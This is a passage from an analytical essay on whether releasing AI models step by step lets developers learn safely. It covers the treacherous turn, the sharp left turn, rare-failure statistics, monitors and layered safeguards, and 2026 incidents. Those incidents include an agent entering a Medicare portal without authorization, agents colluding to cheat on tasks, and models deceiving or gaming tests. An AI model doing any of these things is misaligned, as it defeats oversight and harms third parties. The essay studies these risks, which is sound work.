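So the critics of emergence offer developers some help, provided that the developers find the right hidden quantity to track. In the break-in example, someone who tracked p through the first three models would have forecast 0.95 for the fourth and worked out the 36%. Someone who counted successful break-ins would have seen 1%, 4% and 12% and probably guessed too low. But the harm would still rise abruptly, because the company's losses depend on whether the intruder got in. A pass-or-fail score is therefore the right measure of that harm, even though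 it misleads a scientist about learning.

### Smooth averages, sudden scores

AI capabilities have recently followed a steady overall trend, with some very abrupt changes within it. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra equals about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch has measured since 2024. But Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. Even on this relatively steady index, anyone who had extended that earlier pace from GPT-4 would have forecast about 154 for September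 2026, which is 13 points too low.

Scores on individual tests have been far less steady. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a general-reasoning test made of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best model in the foundation's paper, as revised in April, was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5%. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and on September 3 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation tested Astra again that day with different software around the model, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing its working memory, and Astra scored 99.9%. The model was the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points came from the software.

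The leap also has innocent explanations. A test on which every model starts near zero leaves a lot of room for improvement, and companies can study its format once it is public. A jump in hacking ability is more worrying than a jump in puzzle-solving. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that new models had exceeded the trend it had drawn from earlier ones. By the forecasters' definition, progress in hacking was discontinuous in a year when progress on the general index was not.

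An average can easily hide such changes. Suppose an index averages 20 tests, and with each release a different test goes from 0 to 100 and stays there. The index rises by exactly five points per release, even though each ability appeared all at once. A forecaster could predict the index's next value exactly without knowing whether the next jump would be in poetry or in hacking. Epoch's index is not a plain average and its tests are not so extreme, but a smooth rise in an index is still weak evidence about any one ability it covers.

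Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who writes as thezvi, disputes OpenAI's claim that AI progress is continuous. He names GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible discontinuities. He is reporting how they felt to users, not measuring their capability. But a model can open up a new kind of use without changing the trend in a general capability index, so he and OpenAI could both be describing the same years accurately.

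His main concern is safeguards. Though he doesn't expect AI to go from useless to all-powerful overnight, he expects the precautions that worked for one model to stop working for the next, or to guard against the wrong threat. He thinks these precautions will probably fail just as failures become more dangerous, because greater ability causes both. He also thinks it matters a great deal when a job no longer needs any human. If an AI can do nine of a job's ten parts, the company still employs someone for the tenth, and that person sees what the AI is doing. When the AI learns the tenth part, its ability grows by only a ninth, but the company no longer needs the person who was supervising it.

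Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment on condition that developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

### When a model can resist correction

All the breaks so far would show up in use sooner or later, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom described one that might not show up until it was too late. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines years in which driverless vehicles and military robots occasionally make fatal mistakes. Investigators trace the accidents to poor judgment, engineers build smarter machines, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude from good statistics that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Researchers then develop a far more general system, find that it behaves better the smarter it gets, and let it out. The AI, which cooperated while it was weak, begins without warning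 to pursue its own aims once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

An AI could do this without any change in its goals. *Treacherous Turn*, a short summary of the idea, notes that a weak agent does best by trading with others, while a strong one can take what it wants and resist anyone who tries to shut it down. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave a version in which a slight improvement at concealment reverses the AI's behavior. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean will do nothing suspicious because it expects to get caught, but one that is certain it can hide everything no longer has that reason to hold back.

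Bostrom adds a variant that challenges the idea of learning from releases. An AI might malfunction on purpose in some interesting or reassuring way. Its engineers shut it down, study the failure, believe they have learned something important and place more trust in the next system, which has similar goals. In another variant, the AI deceives no one at first. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and it does excellent work until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve that goal better.

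Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, reaches a similar conclusion by a route that doesn't require the AI to plan ahead. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he argues that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behavior does. Many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately, so a system tends to learn them whatever its developers do. Nothing comparable pulls its goals toward what people want. He expects that at some point its abilities will extend to fields far outside its training and its good behavior will not, and he calls this a "sharp left turn". His evidence is again evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants by giving them hunger and sexual desire. Once people were clever enough to invent condoms, they could satisfy the desire without leaving descendants. He thinks a developer that watches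 its models accept shutdown in games and answer moral questions well would gain a false sense of security.

The evolutionary comparison is disputable. The review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* describes Quintin Pope's reply that people pulled ahead of other animals because they could share so many ideas with one another. Language models can already do that, so he thinks they have no such leap left to make. The review counters that people also judge which ideas make sense and build on the good ones, and that an AI that learned to do both could still go far beyond human knowledge. Beren Millidge disagrees with Soares and thinks good behavior is likely to carry over further than ability. The reviewer thinks the two camps disagree partly because they assume different amounts of human supervision, and is mostly pessimistic. Soares concedes that people have a better chance than natural selection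 had, because they can foresee the problem and adjust their training methods.

Releases can't settle this argument, because models that behave well only while they are weak would produce the same clean record as sound ones. Suppose a developer starts out 70% confident that its line of models is sound. It gives a 20% chance to ordinary faults, which each release would expose half the time, and a 10% chance to models that behave well only while they are weak. After five releases without trouble, the chance of ordinary faults falls to about 1%, and confidence that the models are sound rises to 87%. But the chance that they behave well only while they are weak also rises, to 12%. With these starting figures, no number of clean releases could lift the developer's confidence above 87.5%.

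A theory that predicts good behavior right up to the turn gets no support from good behavior either, and Soares admits that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting him until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without any turn. Without such evidence, the 10% is a matter of judgment, and readers who see no reason for a trained program to have lasting aims of its own will put it much lower.

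### What small steps still buy

OpenAI handles uncertainty about the next model by keeping the steps small, which works for ordinary uncertainty. The economist Steven Callander's model of trial and error shows this precisely. *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error* (Callander 2011) assumes that people don't know how choices lead to outcomes and learn by watching the choices others made before them. It represents the unknown relationship as a Brownian motion, an unbroken line that wanders at random. Bardhi and Callander, reviewing later work of this kind, describe this as the most common way to represent it. Callander applied his model to new products. In the case of AI, the horizontal axis is an AI model's capability, and the height of the line is how badly it behaves.

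In a Brownian motion, the uncertainty about a point grows with the square root of its distance from the last point that anyone has tried. If σ is the uncertainty after one unit, the standard deviation of the surprise after a step of size s is

σ√s.

Suppose σ is 1 and the developer wants to advance ten units. One large step brings a typical surprise of √10, or about 3.2, while ten steps of one unit bring a typical surprise of 1 each. The smaller steps help only if the developer repairs what it finds before moving on, because ten unrepaired surprises add up to the same 3.2. If a release does serious damage when behavior worsens by more than 3 units at once, the chance of serious damage is about 17% for the single large step and about 1.3% in total for ten small steps with full repair after each.

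Jumps are different. Let them strike at random, at a rate of 0.02 for each unit of capability. The chance of meeting at least one on the way is then

1 − e^(−0.02 × 10) = 18%,

and the size of the steps doesn't appear in it.

| Size of each step | Number of steps | Typical surprise per step, without jumps | Chance of a jump in any one step | Chance of a jump somewhere on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
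| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.2 | 9.5% | 18% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.7 | 1.0% | 18% |

These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows the real rate of jumps or has a unit of capability in which to state it, and the rate may change along the path.

Even if a developer can't avoid a jump, taking small steps makes it easier to recognize. A jump that worsens behavior by 4 units is four times the typical surprise of a one-unit step, but only 1.3 times that of a ten-unit step, where it could pass for ordinary drift. The jump is also easier to explain, because less else has changed since the last model, and the developer can go back to that model as a close substitute. If the jump comes on the fourth of ten small steps, the developer can stop before taking the other six. None of this helps if the first jump does irreparable damage.

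The sum also treats jumps as accidents, but developers choose some of them. A developer decides when a model gets a browser, a bank account or a week to work alone. It could release a more capable model with the old tools and add the new tools later, so that a change in behavior has one likely cause. This would take longer and might lose the developer customers.

Small steps in capability do little against a model that behaves well only while it is weak, because its measured behavior stays the same and there is no surprise to notice. They may also make people careless. A forum post, *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, compares gradual AI progress with the atomic bomb and the particle collider at CERN, which each had one distinct line to cross. From very few examples, it guesses that people will stop a project at such a line if someone can make a clear case that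 the risk is real. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers seem more likely to take each step without reassessing the risk, because each differs so little from the one before.

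## Failures too rare or too harmful to learn from

Releasing models in steps of any size helps a developer only if failures appear in time and leave something to repair. Premise 3 of the argument for iterative deployment is that developers' errors are small enough to survive. A very rare failure can stay hidden until millions of people use the model, and a very harmful one may leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Even an error that society easily survives can kill the person it happens to.

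### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model gets through N conversations without a certain failure. If the failure strikes each conversation independently with probability p, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)^N.

N independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20, because at a failure rate of 3/N, a run with no failures would happen only about one time in 20. After 3,000 clean conversations, a developer can be fairly sure that the model fails less than once in 1,000 conversations.

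Now take a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

| Conversations | Chance of seeing the failure at least once | Average number of failures | Limit on the rate if none appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 million | 9.5% | 0.1 | 1 in 333,000 |
| 30 million | 95% | 3 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 100 | a clean record is practically impossible |

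If a model fails once in every 10 million conversations, a developer that tests a million conversations before release will see no failures nine times out of ten. After release, a billion conversations will contain about 100 failures. That hardly matters if the failure is a rude reply, but 100 cases of real help with a poisoning would be a disaster. The simulations by Williams and colleagues cannot measure a failure this rare, because they only measure failures that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages.

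Real conversations are also less informative than the rule implies, because they aren't independent. One person may return to the same subject for weeks, and a trick for getting around a model's safeguards spreads from user to user. If a million conversations come from 50,000 people, and the failure depends on the person's state of mind, the sample gives little more information than 50,000 independent trials. The limit then rises from 3 in a million to about 60 in a million. It doubles if the people or programs checking the conversations recognize only half the failures.

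Researchers can sometimes forecast a failure that they have never seen. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so a request that it usually refuses may still have a small probability of drawing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these probabilities, measured on test requests, to forecast how risk grows with the scale of use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If Q is the chance that a random request draws a harmful answer, and τ is a level of risk that would worry the developer, then the chance of meeting at least one request above that level among n independent ones is

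1 − P(Q ≤ τ)^n.

If one request in 100,000 is that dangerous, 1,000 requests have about a 1% chance of including one, and a million almost certainly will. It is hard to estimate how common such requests are when the test sample contains few or none. The 2026 paper used 7,725 test requests, made by rewording 309 questions 25 times each. It forecast the risk in 70% of them from the other 30% and reports that the method can model risk on unseen requests. This is a fairly easy test, because a random split probably puts rewordings of the same question in both groups.

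Both methods need future requests to resemble past ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* expresses only the hope that this holds for many kinds of risk, and suggests that developers build their tests from earlier use or small trial releases. The main alternative is to search for requests that make a model fail. Such a search can find failures too unusual ever to matter and miss common ones by covering the wrong kinds of requests.

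A developer still cannot apply the old model's limit on the rate of harm to a successor with new abilities. Suppose model A, working as an agent, tries to use a password without permission in one task out of 100,000, and the attempt works one time in 1,000. Harm then occurs once in 100 million tasks. A million tasks with A would almost certainly pass without harm, and the rule of three would then correctly put A's rate below 3 in a million. If model B tries just as often but succeeds half the time, harm occurs 5 times in a million tasks, which is 500 times A's rate and above the limit.

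But the same million tasks would have contained about ten failed attempts by A. A developer that counted attempts as well as harm, and tested B's skill, could have forecast B's rate of harm quite well. This works only for harms that the weaker model was already trying to cause.

### Conditions for trial and error

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States had handled five risks, including toxic chemicals, nuclear power and recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. They argue that trial and error works well only if the effects of errors are "bearably mild" and understandable feedback arrives fairly soon after the decision.

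Pesticides came closer to meeting these conditions than the two had expected. In the late nineteenth century beekeepers noticed that spraying was killing their bees, and entomologists confirmed it by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying as usual. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers to wait until the trees had finished blooming. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for lettuce and tomatoes despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders. It reversed the decision after workers at the Texas plant that made leptophos fell seriously ill. Americans were probably safer from pesticides in the 1980s than a generation earlier, but the lessons had come from harm to workers and wildlife. Feedback could also be very slow, and persuasive evidence against DDT took some 25 years to accumulate.

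Where the two conditions fail, Morone and Woodhouse would change the situation until the conditions hold, rather than give up trial and error for better forecasts. American regulators came closest to this with recombinant DNA. In the 1970s they prohibited the riskiest experiments and required containment for the others in proportion to their danger. Scientists then deliberately tested worst cases, and regulators relaxed the rules in stages as the results came in. Woodhouse, who later wrote with Collingridge, called this kind of strategy intelligent trial and error.

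It is important that the regulators protected people first and learned from experience afterward. The weakness of OpenAI's early models provided some protection when they were released. As models improve, a developer has to replace that protection with deliberate safeguards before the next release, or it will be relying on trial and error alone.

Worst-case tests are also easier in some fields than in others. Biologists could stage the accident they feared inside a secure laboratory. Nuclear engineers could have melted down a reactor on purpose in a remote place, but one test would have shown only one of the many courses a meltdown can take, so they tested parts of the problem instead. In AI, testers can learn a good deal by letting a model steal fake passwords on an isolated computer, but they can't stage a whole society's response to a model that resists correction.

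The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky saw trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers in order to avoid large ones. He opposed any rule that would forbid a trial until someone had shown that it could not go wrong, and he thought people who never make small mistakes lose the ability to cope with surprises. This is a good argument for releasing a model whose worst failures are embarrassing or costly, but it doesn't support releasing one whose first failure might be the kind of large danger he wanted to avoid.

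### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks AI will eventually reach a point where a failure is too harmful to learn from. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that developers must succeed at aligning an AI with what people want on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everyone, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can test their methods only before an AI is able to overpower humanity, but need those methods to work afterward.

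The argument is that earlier tries with weaker systems, however many there are, aren't true rehearsals, because any system that people can safely fail with differs from the dangerous one in the respect that matters. OpenAI's hope of avoiding "one shot to get it right" therefore doesn't directly answer it. Releasing ten weaker models gives a developer ten tries at a different problem, and the two sides disagree about how different it is.

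One reply is that large failures rarely come without smaller ones. Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American nuclear plant, gave people living within fifty miles an average dose below 1% of the natural background radiation they receive each year. It also exposed poor management and errors in maintenance, operation and design, and regulators responded by changing operator training, control panels and emergency procedures. A simple sum shows how much such warnings can be worth. If near misses happen 100 times as often as the disaster they foreshadow, and both occur at random, the chance that the disaster comes first is 1 in 101. If engineers need five near misses before they understand the fault, the chance of disaster before the fifth is

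1 − (100/101)^5,

or about 5%.

The reply holds when the small failure and the large one share a cause, someone records the small one, and the developer repairs the fault before making the system more powerful. Clumsy attempts by weak models to steal passwords would meet the first condition, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might too. The reply fails for Bostrom's treacherous turn, because an AI that behaves well until it can win produces no near misses to record. Much therefore depends on whether models acquire bad aims before they become good at hiding them. If they do, their early misbehavior will be visible and incompetent, and developers who take it seriously can learn from it. Yudkowsky can answer that developers may train the visible misbehavior away and leave the aims in place.

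Another reply is that a catastrophe may require several safeguards to fail at once. Suppose a monitor misses one harmful attempt in 100, and the limits on a model's access fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in one attempt in 10,000. The developer will also see each safeguard fail alone many times before they fail together, so it can strengthen them in time. But this estimate is too low if the failures have a common cause. If one attempt in 1,000 finds a weakness that defeats both safeguards, the combined failure rate rises to about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times the earlier figure.

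For many accidents, such as a steam leak inside a containment building, it is reasonable to assume that safeguards fail independently, because the accident isn't aimed at their weaknesses. The assumption is poor for an intelligent attacker, whether a person or a model, who gains most by finding a weakness the safeguards share. Layers of safeguards therefore work well against ordinary faults and careless users, but much less well against the system Yudkowsky has in mind. They still help if that system is not yet skilled enough to find the shared weakness, so the answer again depends on how capable the model is.

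Neither side has direct evidence about such a system, and the replies don't refute the claim that there is a first critical try. At best, they show that developers could get a lot of relevant practice before it. A developer who can't say which near misses to expect first, or which safeguards are truly separate, has no good reason to rely on either reply.

### Users as experimental subjects

A harm that is "bearably mild" for a society of millions can still kill someone. Van de Poel, who treats new technologies as social experiments, addresses this problem by asking what would make such an experiment ethical. Medicine has had codes for experiments on people since the Nuremberg Code, which was written after the Nazi experiments. He traces the rules in three of these codes to four principles: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just.

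Van de Poel finds informed consent, which textbook writers on engineering ethics had already proposed, unworkable for technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone whom a technology could affect. Asking each of them would also give every individual a veto, however large the benefit to others. And nobody can supply the information that consent requires if the risks are still unknown. He replaces individual consent with weaker conditions. People must receive information, a democratically legitimate body must approve the experiment, and participants must be able to influence it and withdraw from it. Because a majority might still sacrifice a few people, he adds protection for the vulnerable, a fair distribution of risks and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm.

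He calls his full list of 16 conditions a first attempt. The table applies ten of them to the public release of a chatbot.

| van de Poel's condition | Public release of a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first | Not met by the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, since OpenAI knew about the risk of flattery and had no launch test for it |
| Monitor for harm, and be able to change or stop the experiment | Largely met while the developer runs the model itself, but not once it publishes the parameters |
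| Contain harm as far as reasonably possible | Partly met by filters and account bans, which some users get around |
| Scale up deliberately | Not met when an update reaches hundreds of millions of people in two days |
| Inform the subjects | Partly met, since users know they are using a chatbot but may not hear of a change to it |
| Get approval from a democratically legitimate body | Not met where the company alone decides |
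| Let subjects withdraw | Met for users, but not for people whom a user harms |
| Protect vulnerable subjects | In dispute, especially for children |
| Reverse harm, or compensate for it | Impossible to reverse a death, and families are suing for compensation |

The condition on scale is the most clearly connected to learning. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, and a developer needs to see five cases to recognize it. Among a million users, five cases appear in half a week. Among 500 million, they appear within minutes, but if the developer takes three days to collect the reports and act, the fault will have harmed more than 2,000 people. Nearly all the additional harm at the larger scale adds nothing to what the developer learns.

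Small trials teach little about rare failures. If a fault harms one user in 100 million each week, a trial with a million users would take nearly two years on average to produce the first case. A small trial protects people from common faults but is likely to miss rare ones, so a careful developer still has to widen the release eventually and monitor it well enough to notice the first few cases.

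The philosopher Moti Mizrahi rejects iterative deployment in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023). He calls it empty as a safety measure, because repeatedly releasing a product with known problems does nothing to fix them. He argues that no one would accept a company selling a drug with known safety problems so that people could get a feel for it. He wants companies to prove their products safe on informed volunteers before selling them to everyone.

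He is right about the burden of proof and about consent, but his comparison also shows why release can't be avoided entirely. Drug regulators require trials before approval, and companies keep studying a drug in a larger population afterward, as he notes. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients in which a side effect never appears can't rule out that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. In medicine, though, an outside authority decides when to move from the small group to the large one. A chatbot's developer, unlike a drug's, can also keep changing the product after approval, so the results of a single trial would not stay valid for long.

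### Lawsuits over deaths

Families now argue in court that these experiments have killed people. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 new complaints on October 13 and 14 alone. Eight came from state attorneys general, four from private individuals, and one was a proposed class action over children's data. Florida had sued in June. The group Tech Justice Law had already filed a dozen suits in California with other lawyers, and the courts there have combined many of them into one proceeding. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its harmful products were safe. They also allege that it rushed from one model release to the next with too little safety testing, which is close to saying that it deployed iteratively without learning from each release.

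The allegations in the individual cases are unproven. Matt and Maria Raine sued in 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's reply that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm. Another family alleges that GPT-4o drew up a plan for their daughter, Bowen Wan, to stop taking her epilepsy medication. She died in February 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued.

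Withdrawing GPT-4o was not enough if a later allegation is true. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that on March 30, more than six weeks after GPT-4o left the consumer app, Mathias asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that he died on April 22. His parents allege that the chatbot knew his age and that OpenAI alerted no one. They want children's access restricted until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe, which would apply van de Poel's conditions on prior testing and vulnerable people.

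The number of deaths among a chatbot's users isn't enough to establish that it is dangerous. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 users would die by suicide in a year whatever the chatbot did. Among 500 million users, that is 50,000 deaths. A fault that caused 500 more would raise the total by only 1%, which would be hard to detect amid the differences between years and countries. The conversations are better evidence, but even a disturbing one doesn't establish what the person would have done without it. Courts have to decide that case by case. A developer looking for lessons can act on weaker evidence, because it is reasonable to repair a fault that only may have contributed to a death.

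Some of the plaintiffs are suing over what another person did after using ChatGPT. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes 30 complaints from people present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, following suits by the families of seven other victims. One of the earlier suits alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's account for planning gun violence eight months before. OpenAI closed the account, and says it did not know until after the shooting that she had opened another. The plaintiffs allege that its reviewers recommended telling the police and that company officials overruled them. OpenAI disputes their description of how it made the decision. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI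 argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

If the Tumbler Ridge allegations are true, OpenAI had the kind of warning that the near-miss reply depends on, and the warning did not prevent the deaths. Students and teachers could not withdraw from the experiment, whatever terms the user had accepted. In late 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that families in a San Francisco court were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

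## Whether the lessons arrive before the next release

Premise 4 of the argument for iterative deployment is that developers learn from one model and apply the lesson before they release the next. This works only if warnings reach people who can act on them in time. In 2026 OpenAI took 54 days to notice that one of its agents had entered a government website, and another 29 to tell the government.

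### Five stages and the time available

A lesson passes through five stages: a model does harm, somebody notices, the developer works out what happened, it corrects the fault, and the news reaches others who need it. In the condition F + R < T, F is the time it takes to notice the harm, R is the time it takes to understand and correct the fault, and T is the number of months between releases. The condition leaves out the spread of the news because a developer can improve its next model without telling anyone. But if the developer keeps the lesson private, a rival whose model has the same fault can't learn from it, and victims can't fix a vulnerability they don't know about.

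A lesson that arrives after the next release can still help with later models. The number of successors released with the fault is (F + R) / T, rounded down, where F + R is the time the lesson takes and T is the time between releases. If a lesson takes five months and the developer releases a model every two months, the first two successors have the fault and the third does not.

The time between releases is short. The top model on Epoch AI's list of record-setting models changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model held its place for about seven weeks. That is the pace of the whole industry, so it matters most for lessons that have to pass between companies. In its main line, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 by July and GPT-6 Astra in September, an average of a little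 over two months apart.

Most of these were small updates, but the intervals between them still matter, because calculator hacking, the fault that the developer's forecasts later missed so badly, first appeared in one of them, GPT-5.1. Almost any lesson would arrive within the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6, but counting only that interval would leave out the release where the fault began.

The deadline for using a lesson can fall well before the release. A developer can add a filter to a finished model on its last day of testing, but must settle the training data before final training begins. If releases are T months apart and final training and testing take L months, the developer has only T − L months to learn anything that requires different training. With two months between releases and six weeks of final work, that leaves about two weeks.

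### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research task about how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. After having trouble getting the figures, the model gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and read public and non-public files. The portal held totals, not patients' records, and neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the model had reached anyone's personal information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

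Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. The dates below are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
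| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |
| October 6 | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| November 10 | The government accepts 18 recommendations from its review | 144 |

Noticing the breach took longest, even though OpenAI was running the model itself and had records of what it did. Nobody had searched those records, so OpenAI found the breach only after the July attack on Hugging Face led it to review billions of past test and training runs. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day, or about $180 million a year, on having AI models read such records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Collingridge warned that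 monitoring is expensive, and this is roughly what one developer pays to check past runs for a single class of fault.

OpenAI then waited 29 days before writing to Australia. It said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the October hearing that the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to anyone affected, and that it had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

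The wait doesn't seem to have made the notice accurate. OpenAI wrote in its September 10 email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, the company listed credentials among the things the model had accessed, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

The Australian side was quicker, though not by design. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff took almost 36 hours to begin dealing with the email. Although a weekend followed, the agency shut the portal less than six days after the email arrived. Australia therefore did not know about the breach for 83 of the 88 days that the portal stayed open. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese called both the delay and the way OpenAI gave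 notice unacceptable. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

Fifty-four days is slightly longer than the typical record-setting model stays on top. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3, a week before it wrote to Australia. By the rollout it had known about the breach for three weeks, so it had some time to apply the lesson to Astra's safeguards. It says it has since added network restrictions and monitoring. Premise 4 may therefore have held, narrowly, for the developer, but it failed for the owner of the portal.

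No customer had used the model, so this lesson did not come from a release. It is still good evidence about how quickly developers learn, because a developer will find it harder to trace harm from agents that belong to thousands of customers and do tasks the developer didn't set.

### Other slow lessons and a quick one

The Medicare case was not unusual in 2026. In May, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programmers' website, using it as a message board to swap ways to cheat on their tasks. Two outside researchers uncovered this in late August, and it became public on September 4, according to The Next Web. OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The company later said it had kept quiet because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety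 challenges remain*.

On September 16 OpenAI published reports on six more cases of models acting against their instructions. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the company had discovered one of them 38 days earlier, on August 9. It had discovered another, from the training of GPT-5.6, 69 days earlier, on July 9, and several 114 days earlier, on May 25. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also reported such incidents months late.

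At the same time, OpenAI set itself a goal of publishing simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Medicare breach would probably have counted as complex. The deadlines also start only after somebody has spotted the problem, so they would not have applied during the first 54 days.

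Developers can be much faster. On February 7, 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. Within days they were publishing conversations in which it had insulted or threatened them, and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose reported that it had declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft found that the trouble came mostly in long conversations, and on February 17, ten days after the launch, it limited users to five questions per session. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update even faster.

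These cases differ from the Medicare breach in who could see the fault. Bing's users saw it as it happened and had good reason to publish it, and Microsoft could change the limit for everyone at once. When an agent enters a stranger's computer, the person who set the task may see only an answer, and the stranger may see nothing. Release speeds up learning about faults that users can see, because more people are there to notice them. It helps much less with faults that are hidden from the people involved, which will become more common as developers sell agents that work alone.

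The Bing fix was also incomplete. A five-question limit kept people out of the conversations in which the model misbehaved but did not change the model. A quick fix can give a developer less reason to finish the slower work of understanding the fault.

### Time for society to adapt

OpenAI also defends gradual release as a way of giving society time to adapt, which doesn't depend on improving the next model. If banks, schools and government agencies can protect themselves against what a model does, it matters less if the developer is slow to fix it.

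*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi, Greaves and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of spread, as distinct from limiting the ability or its spread. People can adapt by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, or remedying the damage afterward. In voice-cloning fraud, for example, police can make the crime riskier to attempt, banks can call customers back before moving large sums, and insurers can repay victims. None of these measures requires changing the model. The paper recommends adaptation as a complement to controls on developers, partly because such controls become less practical as more companies can build advanced systems.

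When a model has a dangerous ability, the lessons need to arrive before another developer publishes the parameters of a comparable model, rather than before the original developer's next release. While one company runs the only model with that ability, it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Once a comparable model's parameters are public, anyone can run it without safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that such open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That is an average over general ability, and the gap for a particular skill, such as breaking into computers, could be longer or shorter.

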